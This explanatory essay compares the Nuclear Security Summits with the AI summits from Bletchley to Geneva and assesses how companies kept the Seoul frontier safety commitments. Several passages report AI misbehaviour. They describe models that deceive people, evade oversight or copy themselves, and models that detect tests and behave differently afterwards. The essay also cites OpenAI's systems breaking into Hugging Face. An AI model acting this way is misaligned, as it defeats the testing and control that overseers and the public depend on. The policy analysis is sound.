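By the end of 2010 Ukraine had shipped about 46% of the 234 kg of highly enriched uranium it eventually removed, slightly less than it had promised. The last shipment crossed the Russian border on 25 March 2012, the day before leaders met in Seoul, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Ukraine removed all HEU from its territory* (2012). In return, the United States supplied low-enriched fuel and agreed to build a research facility in Kharkiv. Britain helped pay for the removals.

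"All" was a slight exaggeration, because the agreement let Ukraine keep a small amount for research, probably no more than a few hundred grams, which is far too little for a bomb. The pledge took on unexpected importance in 2014, when Russia seized Crimea, including Sevastopol, where a university had held 25 kg of the uranium.

This is good evidence that a summit can change what a government does, because the obstacle was political and disappeared just when the invitation was at stake. But the summit was not the only change. Yanukovych had taken office that February and may have wanted an early success with Washington. The Kyiv reactor had already switched to low-enriched fuel in 2008 and 2009, and an existing American programme carried out the removals. The summit's most likely contribution was to get Ukraine to decide in 2010 and finish by 2012, rather than hold more talks.

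### Counting the results

The Arms Control Association counted 67 pledges that 30 countries made in 2010, and about 80% of them were complete before the Seoul summit. The US government later counted more than 260 pledges at the first three summits, with over three-quarters carried out. *The Nuclear Security Summits* (Kutchesfahani, Davenport and Connolly, 2018) counted more than 935 across all four, an average of about 18 per country. It is the main independent review, but it relies largely on governments' reports about themselves.

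These totals count different things. The 2018 review lists a master's course in nuclear security among Algeria's achievements, which is useful but much less significant than giving up 234 kg of HEU. The amount of material removed is a better measure. By the White House's count, enough material for over 150 nuclear weapons was removed or diluted at more than 50 facilities in 30 countries. Japan alone gave up more than 500 kg of HEU and plutonium, which it had pledged to do at The Hague and completed in 2016.

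Kutchesfahani and colleagues list 14 countries that got rid of all their highly enriched uranium (HEU) between December 2010 and August 2017. *A New Era for Nuclear Security* (Malin and Roth, 2016) counts 18 countries cleared of HEU by spring 2016. Kutchesfahani and colleagues also describe Central and Eastern Europe as free of HEU, which is true only if one leaves out Belarus, where Malin and Roth report a remaining stock in 2016.

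The summits also supported an amendment to a 1980 convention that required countries to protect civilian nuclear material only while it was crossing borders. The amendment, agreed in 2005, extended this requirement to domestic storage and use, but two-thirds of the convention's members had to ratify it before it could take effect. According to figures from Bunn and colleagues, 24 countries ratified it before 2009, another 49 in the next four years, and 20 more by March 2016. The leaders in Seoul wanted the amendment in force by 2014, but it took effect two years late. The United States itself ratified it only in 2015, after Congress had argued for seven years over provisions on wiretapping and the death penalty.

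### What would have happened anyway

The largest success associated with the summits resulted mainly from a deal that Washington and Moscow had made in 1993. Among the accomplishments of the 2014 summit, the Arms Control Association lists the conversion of 500 tonnes of Russian HEU into fuel for American power stations. That was enough HEU for about 20,000 warheads, more than a hundred times the number of weapons in the White House's tally of removals. But the conversion was already due to finish around 2014 under the original deal.

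The UN Security Council had also acted before Obama's speech. In 2004 it passed Resolution 1540, which ordered every country to protect its nuclear material. An analyst at the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, argued that this binding order had accomplished far more than the first summit's list of voluntary steps. But the resolution does not define adequate protection, so a government can claim to comply without changing much.

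Five of the 14 cleared countries (Austria, Ghana, Jamaica, Serbia and Uzbekistan) never took part in the summits, so American officials could evidently remove uranium without inviting a country's leader to one. South Africa attended and still kept its large stock. But an invitation may well have been decisive in a few difficult cases like Ukraine.

The timing of these projects is stronger evidence that the summits had an effect. Mexico and Ukraine both finished their removals in the month of the Seoul summit. China converted a research reactor to low-enriched fuel in March 2016, just before the final summit, and Argentina announced there that it had eliminated the last of its HEU. Officials may have timed some announcements for the summits, but the work itself still had to be finished first. The deadlines probably sped up several projects by months and perhaps by years.

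The evidence on the treaty is similar. Ratifications per year roughly doubled after the Prague speech, but parliaments often take several years to approve a treaty, so some increase was likely anyway. By 2018, 47 of the 53 summit countries had joined the amendment, compared with about two-thirds of the convention's other members. Part of that gap must be due to which countries the Americans invited, since they chose ones with nuclear material, which had more reason to join. Overall, the summits made governments act sooner, but they probably account for only a minority of the total reduction in nuclear material.

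### What the summits left out

More than 80% of the world's weapons-usable material was outside civilian programmes, as Pomper points out, and the summits did almost nothing about it. Nuclear-armed states would not discuss with 50 other governments how they guarded their weapons. This omission was serious, but less so than the 80% figure suggests, because a thief needs only enough material for one bomb and a university laboratory may be easier to rob than an army base. By 2013, in countries without nuclear weapons, every site that had held enough high-quality HEU for the simplest type of bomb had either been cleared of it or received major security improvements.

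Governments also never agreed on how well to protect nuclear sites. Malin and Roth found that at least six countries had no armed guards at their nuclear facilities in 2016, including the Netherlands, which had hosted the previous summit. A White House official told Reif and Horner (*Summit Looks Ahead Amid Concerns*, 2016) that there was not enough support for binding standards, and pointed out that the amendment alone had taken over a decade.

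No inspectors checked the pledges, and before the Seoul summit governments rejected a proposal for a common reporting form. Each government could therefore report its successes and leave out its failures. Even honest reports could be wrong, because a government may not know how good its own security is. In 2012 protesters broke into Y-12, an American site that stores highly enriched uranium. Bunn and colleagues write that before the break-in, officials in Washington would have rated the site's security programme among their best.

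Uranium removals are much easier to confirm than security improvements, because a shipment can be weighed and the supplier country can say whether it arrived. This probably helps explain why the summits did best on removals. It may also have encouraged leaders to choose removals over less visible improvements.

US funding for international nuclear security also fell, from over $800 million in 2012 to just over $500 million in 2016. This was partly because some projects had finished and work in Russia had ended, but the drop delayed important work elsewhere.

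### Russia stays away

For more than 20 years, American and Russian officials worked together to improve security at nuclear sites in Russia and dozens of other countries. In late 2014, months after it seized Crimea, Russia ended most of this cooperation and announced that it would not attend the 2016 summit. Russia and the United States together held about 80% of the world's weapons-usable material, so Russia's absence did more damage than almost any other country's could have.

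Vladimir Putin later said that the organisers had invited Russia to help draft only one of the five action plans, and that a major nuclear power could not attend a summit if it had no influence over the final texts. The complaint was reasonable, but Russia cut its direct cooperation with the United States at about the same time, which suggests that the conflict over Ukraine mattered more than the drafting. The summits could get smaller countries to act because those countries wanted good relations with Obama, but Russia had no similar incentive once relations broke down.

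### The successors to the summits

Leaders at the final summit agreed on action plans for the UN, the IAEA, Interpol, and two voluntary groups that work against nuclear terrorism and the spread of weapons. The plans were meant to continue the leaders' work through normal channels. Trevor Findlay, a nuclear policy scholar quoted by Reif and Horner, called the IAEA's plan "more wish list than action plan", since it gave the agency no new powers or money.

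The former sherpas, the officials who had prepared the summits for their leaders, were to keep meeting once a year in a smaller Nuclear Security Contact Group. Reif and Horner report that 29 countries signed up at the summit, while the Arms Control Association puts the number at 40. Countries that had not attended the summits could also join. Canada led the group first, then Jordan.

The IAEA's ministerial meetings were the most important successor to the summits, and they have been a disappointment. At the first one after the summits, in December 2016, the Americans tried and largely failed to persuade ministers to bring specific pledges. Holgate wrote in an essay for Kutchesfahani and colleagues that the old disputes over funding, military material and disarmament came mostly from countries that had been active in the summits, so the larger membership was not the main problem. Those countries'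 leaders had set the disputes aside for two days every two years, but their officials returned to them once the leaders stopped meeting. In 2024 the ministerial meeting could not agree on a final statement.

The physical results have lasted better than the political ones. Uranium that a country has shipped out stays out even if its government loses interest, and the amended treaty is still in force. The United States also continues to help remove radioactive material from other countries without a summit. In August 2026 the US National Nuclear Security Administration announced that it had helped remove a radioactive cobalt source from Guatemala (NNSA, 2026). The cobalt could be used in a dirty bomb but not in a nuclear weapon.

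Ten years after the last summit, Holgate writes that the world's holdings of nuclear material are still growing while leaders give the problem less attention. The summits were also not designed to protect nuclear sites from armies. When Russian troops seized Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station in March 2022, guards and fences meant to stop terrorists were little use.

### Whether the leaders should have stopped

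The leaders had several good reasons to make 2016 their last summit. They were tired of the meetings, and Frontline's *Summit fatigue* reported signs of this as early as Seoul in 2012. Many of the easier pledges were complete, so leaders would have had less to announce at later summits. A fixed end also gave governments a final deadline. Moving the work to the IAEA allowed countries that resented the original guest list to take part.

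The argument against ending the summits is that no other body could make up for the loss of leaders' attention. Pomper warned that nuclear security would become a technical subject again until terrorists carried out an attack. His warning has largely proved correct, and Holgate complained within two years that officials often seemed to have forgotten what their leaders had promised.

However, it doesn't follow that the same summits should have continued every two years. Progress had already slowed between 2014 and 2016, while the summits were still being held, and another one would not have brought Russia back. Malin and Roth suggested a less demanding alternative, in which leaders would discuss nuclear security alongside the G20 about once every four years. This would have kept a deadline for slower work, such as converting reactors, without requiring 50 leaders to make a special trip. Ending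 the series was defensible, but it was probably a mistake not to set a later date when leaders would have to account for their promises.

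## The AI summits from Bletchley Park to Geneva

The Nuclear Security Summits kept to one subject for six years. The AI summits also began with one subject, the dangers of the most capable AI models, but each host was free to change it. Four summits took place between November 2023 and February 2026, and Switzerland will host a fifth in June 2027. Over the first four, the number of governments endorsing the final text more than tripled, while the dangers that had prompted the series disappeared from the text.

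### Bletchley Park, November 2023

Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, hosted the first summit on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, where British codebreakers worked during the Second World War. He aimed to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI, according to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). He invited China despite objections from members of his own party.

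Ministers from 28 countries and the European Union met on the first day. On the second day, Sunak met a smaller group of governments, without China, to discuss how to test new models. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), a University of Oxford policy memo, calls this a two-pronged approach. Few heads of government came. Giorgia Meloni of Italy was the only other G7 leader there, and the United States sent Vice President Kamala Harris.

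All the governments present agreed to a declaration on the first day. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) is best known for its warning that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The signatories were especially worried about cyberattacks and biotechnology. They resolved to study the risks together, develop their own policies and meet again in 2024.

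A government could hardly break such promises, since each could decide for itself which policies were appropriate. The summit's achievement was getting the United States and China to sign the same warning. According to a ministerial statement to the UK Parliament, it also started work that continued afterwards, including a scientific report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and a British AI Safety Institute, the first of its kind. The UK government (2023) also announced the hosts of the next summits, so the series could continue without a new organisation.

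### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the next summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. Leaders met by video on the first day and ministers met in Seoul on the second. Beforehand, Sunak and President Yoon Suk Yeol published a joint article promoting "innovation, safety, and inclusivity", according to the Korea Economic Institute's *Major Commitments Launched at the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The leaders of ten countries and the EU then called these "inter-related goals" in the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (UK government, 2024). The agenda now included economic growth and wider access to AI as well as safety.

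The *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024, available from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications) is more specific about danger than any other text from the summits. In it, ministers recognised that a model could pose severe risks if it helped people make chemical or biological weapons, or if it could "evade human oversight" by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They planned to identify thresholds beyond which such risks would be severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit in France.

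A threshold of this kind links a test result to an obligation. For example, governments might agree that a developer must not release a model that can guide an untrained person through making a nerve agent until its safeguards prevent this. Outsiders could then test the model and say whether the developer had complied. The plan could have given later summits something to verify, as uranium shipments did for the nuclear summits. But neither the Paris nor the New Delhi declaration contains thresholds.

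Twenty-seven countries and the EU supported the ministers' statement. Velasco and colleagues count the same participants at Seoul as at Bletchley, but China, Brazil and Ireland did not sign the statement, while Mexico and New Zealand were new signatories. The most precise text on losing control of AI therefore lacked the support of China, one of the two countries that mattered most. However, a Chinese company joined the separate safety commitments that AI developers made at Seoul.

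### Paris, February 2025

Emmanuel Macron hosted the third summit, the AI Action Summit, on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, as co-chair. Macron used it to attract business, announcing €109 billion of private investment in AI in France. The organisers expected more than 90 countries to attend. Down To Earth's *AI Summit 2025* (2025) lists five themes: AI for the public good, the future of work, innovation and culture, global governance, and trust. Safety, the whole subject at Bletchley, was now part of the trust theme.

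The Paris summit's final statement called for inclusive and sustainable AI. The copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada praises an "open, multi-stakeholder and inclusive approach" and links AI to the UN's development goals. Down To Earth counted 58 countries supporting the statement, including China, while BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* counted 60. Hallam (2025) reported in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* that France and India had persuaded China to sign, but not the UK or the US.

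The American refusal probably reflected the new administration's opposition to strict AI regulation. Donald Trump had returned to office three weeks earlier and had immediately revoked his predecessor's main order on AI safety. His vice president, JD Vance, told delegates that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". American officials also reportedly disliked the words "sustainable and inclusive AI", according to The Independent's *UK and US have refused to sign ‘inclusive’ AI declaration at summit*.

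Britain gave almost the opposite reason. A government spokesperson told the BBC that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not adequately address harder questions about national security. Downing Street denied that it was following the Americans. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found it hard to tell what the government disagreed with in the statement. UKAI, a trade association, welcomed the decision, partly because it kept open the chance to work closely with the United States.

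A year later Britain endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which contains even less on national security, and this time the United States did too. That makes the British explanation harder to accept. Ministers may have lowered their expectations in the meantime, but wanting to stay close to Washington would explain both decisions.

### New Delhi, February 2026

India's AI Impact Summit was the first in the series held in a developing country. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it lasted five days and drew several heads of state and the heads of large technology companies. The article also reports a $200 billion boost for India. Modi wanted to show how poorer countries could use AI. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes a shift in the global agenda from safety to adoption and development.

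India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 countries as endorsing the declaration, plus the EU and a UN agricultural fund. Earlier counts are lower because governments kept joining after the summit. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) gives 88 endorsements on 21 February and 91 three days later. The ministry's list includes Russia and Ukraine, as well as Iran and Israel. Of the countries at Bletchley, only Nigeria and Türkiye are missing.

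Such different governments could agree because the text requires almost nothing of them. The word "voluntary" appears ten times. Governments "take note of" a charter on spreading access to AI, a collection of successful uses and a network of scientific institutions. In diplomacy, taking note of something means acknowledging it without necessarily approving it. On safety, the governments recognise the importance of security and of "industry-led voluntary measures".

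Neither Trump nor Xi attended the summit, which clashed with the Lunar New Year holiday, according to NBC News' *India’s AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos*. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, led the American delegation. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) adds that senior officials from the state and commerce departments went with him, which fits a visit partly about selling American technology.

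In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), Kratsios told the other governments, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He instead offered them American chips and models, loans to help pay for the technology, and technical volunteers from the Peace Corps to help install it. He welcomed the move from "safety" to "action" to "impact" in the summits' names, but suspected the change might be little more than cosmetic.

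The United States still endorsed the declaration. Brookings suggests that Washington may support voluntary cooperation while opposing formal global structures. This fits its later agreement with China to exchange information about AI without setting joint rules. On this reading, the American endorsement in New Delhi was also consistent with the US position in Paris, because India's text contained nothing that Kratsios opposed.

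China sent Chen Jiachang, a vice minister of science and technology. He presented Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, a set of Chinese proposals for international cooperation, according to I-AIIG (2026), an institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing. China also endorsed the declaration. This was the first time since Bletchley that the United States and China had agreed on a summit text, though they promoted very different ideas of how the world should manage AI.

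### Geneva, June 2027

The next summit will take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. Albert Rösti, a member of the Swiss government, announced the dates in July 2026 at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). Switzerland wants to emphasise developing countries' participation. Rösti also said governance should be "operational", meaning it should work in practice.

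The Geneva summit's motto is "Bridging Innovation and Trust". ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit* (2026) reports two priorities: using AI for innovation, well-being and social progress, and creating the conditions for people to develop and use it reliably and responsibly. Loss of control over AI could fall under the second priority, but the published plans don't mention it.

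Fabiola Gianotti, a physicist who ran the CERN laboratory near Geneva from 2016 to 2025, is the government's delegate for the summit. She will help set its themes and recruit senior participants. Her experience is relevant because some researchers have proposed AI laboratories similar to CERN, whose member governments share the cost of equipment that few of them could afford alone. Rösti's ministry, which covers transport, energy, the environment and communications, leads the preparations with the foreign and economics ministries.

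The Swiss government expects to spend nearly 6 million francs and has ruled that sponsors must not influence the agenda or the political results. Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026) calls the budget rather small, though Rösti is confident that the summit will succeed. A small budget need not weaken the summit's text, because negotiations cost little. It could matter more for poorer countries if they need help with travel or sending experts to preparatory meetings.

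### Jobs, loss of control and longer lives

Two of the long-term questions about AI appear in the declarations, though governments have written about them very differently.

| Text | Jobs | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | Employment listed as a field where AI is already in use | "Unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
| Seoul leaders, 2024 | Nothing | Nothing |
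| Seoul ministers, 2024 | Retraining workers to use and develop AI | Models that deceive people, evade oversight or copy themselves |
| Paris, 2025 | A network of observatories to study AI's effects on work | Nothing specific |
| New Delhi, 2026 | Voluntary principles and a handbook on retraining | Nothing |

Since Bletchley, the summit texts have covered work more, mostly by discussing retraining. Retraining makes sense if AI replaces some jobs and creates others. It helps much less if automation accelerates, because a translator who spends two years learning a new trade may find that it has been automated too. None of the texts covers what governments should do if there is too little paid work to retrain for, or how they would replace the taxes that workers now pay.

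The declarations also don't mention the possibility that AI could greatly extend lifespans, though the Bletchley declaration and the Seoul ministers' statement mention health care as a use of AI. The broadest reference to the distant future is in the New Delhi preamble, where governments recognise that their choices will shape the world "that future generations will inherit". The rest of that text is about access, skills, energy and scientific cooperation over the next few years.

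Word counts suggest that the summits have moved away from the subject of risk. "Risk", including compounds such as "risk-based", appears 18 times in the Bletchley declaration, four times in the Seoul leaders' declaration and never in New Delhi's. The New Delhi text also omits the word "safety", and without mentioning risk it cannot commit anyone to reducing it. Such counts are a crude measure, and the Seoul figure understates the attention to danger there because it excludes the ministers' separate statement.

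### The International AI Safety Report

The scientific report announced at Bletchley has continued through these changes. It was first called the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI and is now the International AI Safety Report. An interim version came out just before the Seoul summit. The first full edition followed in January 2025, shortly before Paris, and the second in February 2026, about two weeks before New Delhi. Bengio's team also published two shorter updates in late 2025 because the field was moving too fast for an annual report.

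Bengio chairs the report, and a team of researchers writes it. They review published studies and assess the evidence, but do not recommend policies. Governments and international organisations nominate experts to an advisory panel that comments on drafts, and Britain's institute provides the secretariat. Velasco and colleagues say the project has 75 experts and the support of 30 countries, the UN and the EU. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition.

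Governments nominate advisers to Bengio's team but do not approve its text, so the team can publish within months and reach conclusions that governments dislike. However, governments can ignore those conclusions more easily than those of the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, where government delegates approve the summary of each major report line by line. The IPCC's method takes years, but a government that has accepted every sentence finds it hard to dispute the science later.

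They largely did so in New Delhi, where the declaration does not mention the report. The United States had supported the first edition but reportedly did not back the second. The 2026 edition warned that models were increasingly able to detect when they were being tested, so a model might behave well in a test and differently afterwards. Five months later, OpenAI's systems broke into Hugging Face.

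The report is still probably the summits' most useful product for the long-term questions. It covers both loss of control and effects on employment, which no declaration after Seoul does. It also gives ministers from countries with few AI specialists an account of the evidence that is independent of the AI companies. It is harder to show that the report has changed any government's policy, and its absence from the New Delhi text suggests that its influence on the summits has declined.

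### The institutes and their new names

Government institutes that test AI models are the other lasting product. In the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024), leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed to work together on the science of AI safety. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reported that they would launch a network of safety institutes. The network first met in San Francisco that November, without China as a member. Its founding members were institutes or similar offices from Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States, plus the EU's AI Office.

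The institutes share methods and run joint tests, such as tests of whether AI agents follow safety rules as reliably in other languages as in English. If one institute finds that a model refuses dangerous requests in English but answers them in Swahili, every member can use the result. But the network has no power to stop a release or make a company submit a model.

Most of the names have changed. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, three days after the Paris summit. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June. In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The new name describes technical work that a government can support without accepting any particular view of how dangerous AI is, which probably helped keep the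 United States involved.

The summits deserve part of the credit for the institutes. Britain set up a £100 million taskforce on frontier AI months before Bletchley, and that taskforce became its institute. The United States announced its institute during the summit, although President Biden was already expanding the government's work on AI safety. South Korea pledged to open one at the summit it hosted. Some of these institutes would surely have existed anyway, but it is much less likely that so many would have opened within about a year and formed a network so quickly.

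### Advice for a lasting series

In a memo published in the weeks before the Paris summit, Velasco and colleagues gave three reasons why they thought Bletchley and Seoul had worked well. The summits dealt with the most capable AI, which no other forum did. They were held often enough for each to follow up on the last, and leaders' attendance pushed governments and companies to act.

Henry de Zoete, one of the memo's main authors, had led Britain's work on Bletchley and negotiated for it at Seoul, so this praise is partly his assessment of events he helped organise. The memo is more valuable for its account of the summits' weaknesses. Each summit depended on how quickly one government could organise it. The host chose the guests and the agenda, mostly to suit its own national priorities, and no permanent staff kept track of earlier promises. Later hosts might also know less about advanced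 AI than Britain did.

The memo proposes two tracks, to keep the original subject without excluding everyone else. A core group would negotiate on advanced AI, with major companies taking part, and a much wider group would discuss AI's public benefits. For the core group, the memo suggests the EU and 15 countries, including the United States, China, India and the United Arab Emirates. It also recommends that governments choose the next three hosts within six months. The table compares the memo's main proposals with what had happened by early December 2026.

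| Subject | Proposal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting | Rotate between regions, let core countries bid, and decide two years ahead | The summit moved to Asia and will return to Europe. Geneva was confirmed 16 months ahead |
| Secretariat | A small team that stays from one summit to the next | None announced. The Swiss government is organising Geneva itself |
| Membership | A core group for advanced AI and a wider group for public benefits | One large group and one general text in New Delhi |
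| Agenda | Past, present and future hosts plan together over several years | The host still sets the themes |
| Frequency | Every year, with smaller meetings of ministers and experts in between | Roughly every year until New Delhi, then a gap of 16 months |
| Other bodies | Regular contact with the UN and the institutes' network | Some contact, such as Rösti's announcement at the UN dialogue |

Governments have therefore followed little of the advice. The gaps between summits have grown from about seven months to nine, twelve and now sixteen, even though AI has developed faster. Switzerland would not have qualified as host under the memo's rules, because it isn't on the suggested core list. It does meet the memo's criterion that venues be neutral and acceptable to both the United States and China.

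The memo anticipated the main obstacle, political will. It said that securing this would matter more than any particular design, and that too rigid a structure could drive hosts away. A president who spends money and several days on a summit will want to promote his own priorities. A core group on governing advanced AI would also need the United States, whose government rejects global governance of it, and no secretariat could have solved that problem. A small permanent team would still have been worth having, because it could have asked in Paris what had become of the thresholds promised at Seoul.

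### Whether the wider agenda was a loss

Critics of the change can point out that the subject the summits dropped became more urgent. When OpenAI's systems broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the next summit was 11 months away, and the series had no smaller body that could meet sooner. Ministers at Seoul had described models that evade oversight and planned to define when such a risk became severe. If they had finished that work, governments would have had an agreed standard for judging the incident. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had already called the Paris summit a missed opportunity for similar reasons.

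France chose the five themes of the Paris summit, and decided that safety would no longer be the main subject, before Trump won the election in November 2024. His administration then made a strong safety text much less likely.

Countries outside the original leaders' group had good reasons to want a different agenda. Velasco and colleagues acknowledge the common complaint that "a small club of rich countries" decides for everyone else. Bletchley included Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda on its first day, but all ten countries in the Seoul leaders' declaration are rich. India's technology and outsourcing industry employs more than five million people, and the Philippines has a large call-centre industry. Workers in both industries could lose their jobs to models built in California, but their governments had no place in the leaders' session.

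India also had reason to fear that rich countries would use safety to justify restricting access to AI. Shortly before leaving office, the Biden administration announced limits on advanced AI chip exports that put India in a lower tier than America's closest allies. Kratsios reminded his audience in New Delhi that Trump had repealed those limits. He also argued that a focus on "speculative risks" shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. Kratsios had an interest in making this argument because he was promoting American exports, but a government that cannot buy enough chips may reasonably care more about access than about a danger it cannot create.

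Including these countries has had benefits. Twelve African countries are on the New Delhi list, compared with three at Bletchley, and work became a summit theme only when the agenda widened. Jakob Mökander of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation in London, told NBC News that it is good for the world if people do not see AI only as a race between the United States and China. Any future agreement on superintelligence would also need wide support if developers could avoid it by moving their data centres to a country that had not joined.

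The weakness in this defence is that the new participants received so little. The New Delhi declaration includes no pledge of money, chips or computing time for them, and its charter on access is voluntary. Governments gave up a serious discussion of AI's dangers and got no firm commitments on development in return. They could have invited more participants and still discussed the dangers, as Sunak had shown at Bletchley by holding a large meeting one day and a small one the next.

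Switzerland could use the same arrangement in Geneva. A small group that includes the governments of the main AI developers could resume work on the thresholds left unfinished since Seoul, starting with models that copy themselves or break into other systems. The larger group could negotiate a specific amount of computing time for researchers in poorer countries and a delivery date. Trump's remark in Shenzhen about "minimum guardrails" gives the hosts some reason to invite American officials to the smaller meeting, though Washington may well refuse if the result looks like a global rule.

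## Whether companies kept the safety promises made at Seoul

Ministers at the Seoul summit in May 2024 planned to define when the risks from an AI model become severe, but they never did. Companies promised there to set their own definitions, as part of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. These commitments are easier to check than anything else the AI summits have produced, because each company had to publish a document by a fixed date.

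### What the companies promised

Sixteen companies signed the Seoul commitments on 21 May 2024, including most of the leading American developers, as well as Zhipu AI from China, Mistral from France and G42 from the United Arab Emirates. Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February 2025, days before the Paris summit, according to MLex (2025).

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the full text. Each company undertook to:

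- publish a safety framework by the Paris summit, explaining how it would manage severe risks
- set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable unless the company reduced them
- explain what it would do if a model reached a threshold
- not develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below the thresholds.

The companies also promised to explain what part governments and other outsiders play in assessing their models. They could change their approach if they published their reasons. The text includes no penalties and names no one to judge compliance.

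One threshold in Anthropic's 2025 framework, for example, is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model that reaches it needs stronger protection against misuse and theft.

### Who published a framework

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by an American organisation that tests AI models, accounts for all 20 signatories.

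| Result | Joined in May 2024 | Joined in February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Published a framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| Published something narrower | IBM, Samsung | None |
| Published no framework | Inflection AI, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | 01.AI, MiniMax |

Nine of the original 16 companies had published a finished framework by the Paris summit. Five of them (Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft and Amazon) did so in the week before the summit or on its opening day. xAI published a draft that February and a final version in August.

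Just after the summit, the Midas Project (2025), which monitors AI companies, applied a stricter test and found that most of the original signatories, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had failed to meet at least one part of the promise. Meta was on time but, by this test, fell short on content.

The most recent check is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers evidence up to 3 June 2026. Seven of the nine companies it graded had signed at Seoul. The other two, DeepSeek and Alibaba, never signed. Two of the seven signatories, Mistral and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), still had not published a framework 16 months after the deadline.

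### What the frameworks contain

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the 12 published frameworks. Nine contain capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting deployment, and eight give conditions for halting development. Only those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft contain all three. So by December 2025, six of the 20 signatories had put the core of the promise in writing. METR recorded only whether each element was present, so even these six frameworks may be weak.

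In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies risk management, assessed the quality of the same 12 companies' frameworks in more detail. They used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each from 0% if the framework did not mention it to 100% if the framework met it to the highest standard. Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Google DeepMind scored 20% and Cohere 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could have scored much higher without new science.

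The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, since aviation took decades to develop its safety practices. SaferAI also graded only what companies had written, and a company may behave better or worse than its framework suggests. SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework, which came third. TIME reported in July 2025 that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had scored lower than in October 2024, but SaferAI's first study had also counted other documents, which may explain some of the fall.

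The criticism of vague wording is more convincing than the scores, because anyone can check it against the frameworks. Companies define many thresholds with words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without explaining how to measure them. Most also use phrases like "may consider" for big steps such as pausing development, so they can keep their promises without taking those steps.

Even a precise threshold is of little use if the company can remove it. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which exceeded them on hacking tests. The final framework, published the following month, left those thresholds out.

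### Weaker promises in 2026

Seven outside experts graded companies on 37 indicators for the *AI Safety Index*. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The grades warrant some caution because the Future of Life Institute, which publishes the index, campaigns against building superintelligence, and one indicator is whether a company has endorsed the institute's statement on the subject.

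The index is more useful as a record of how the frameworks have changed. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause unilaterally. Anthropic's February 2026 policy replaced a commitment to pause with a commitment to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. OpenAI's framework also lets it adjust its requirements in response to competitors. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a voluntary system that has begun to erode before governments have a durable replacement.

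A reasonable argument for these changes is that if the most careful company stops and the others continue, the least careful may end up with the most capable model. Anthropic and OpenAI both said in 2026 that they would support a pause if companies in several countries, including China, stopped together under terms that others could verify. But the Seoul text makes no exception for what competitors do. If each of five companies can relax its safeguards once any other does, the least careful company sets the standard for all five.

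Companies have still shown some of the restraint that governments wanted at Seoul. Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model, which could find and exploit unknown software flaws without human guidance, and OpenAI stopped a release in September 2026 over safety concerns. It is hard to know how much the companies' safety frameworks influenced these decisions, since fear of lawsuits or new regulation could have led to the same ones.

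### Google and Gemini 2.5 Pro

The best-known dispute over the commitments concerns Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report their safety tests. According to TIME, Google made the model available to all its free users within days. On 3 April, Google's head of product for Gemini said there was no safety report because the release was "experimental".

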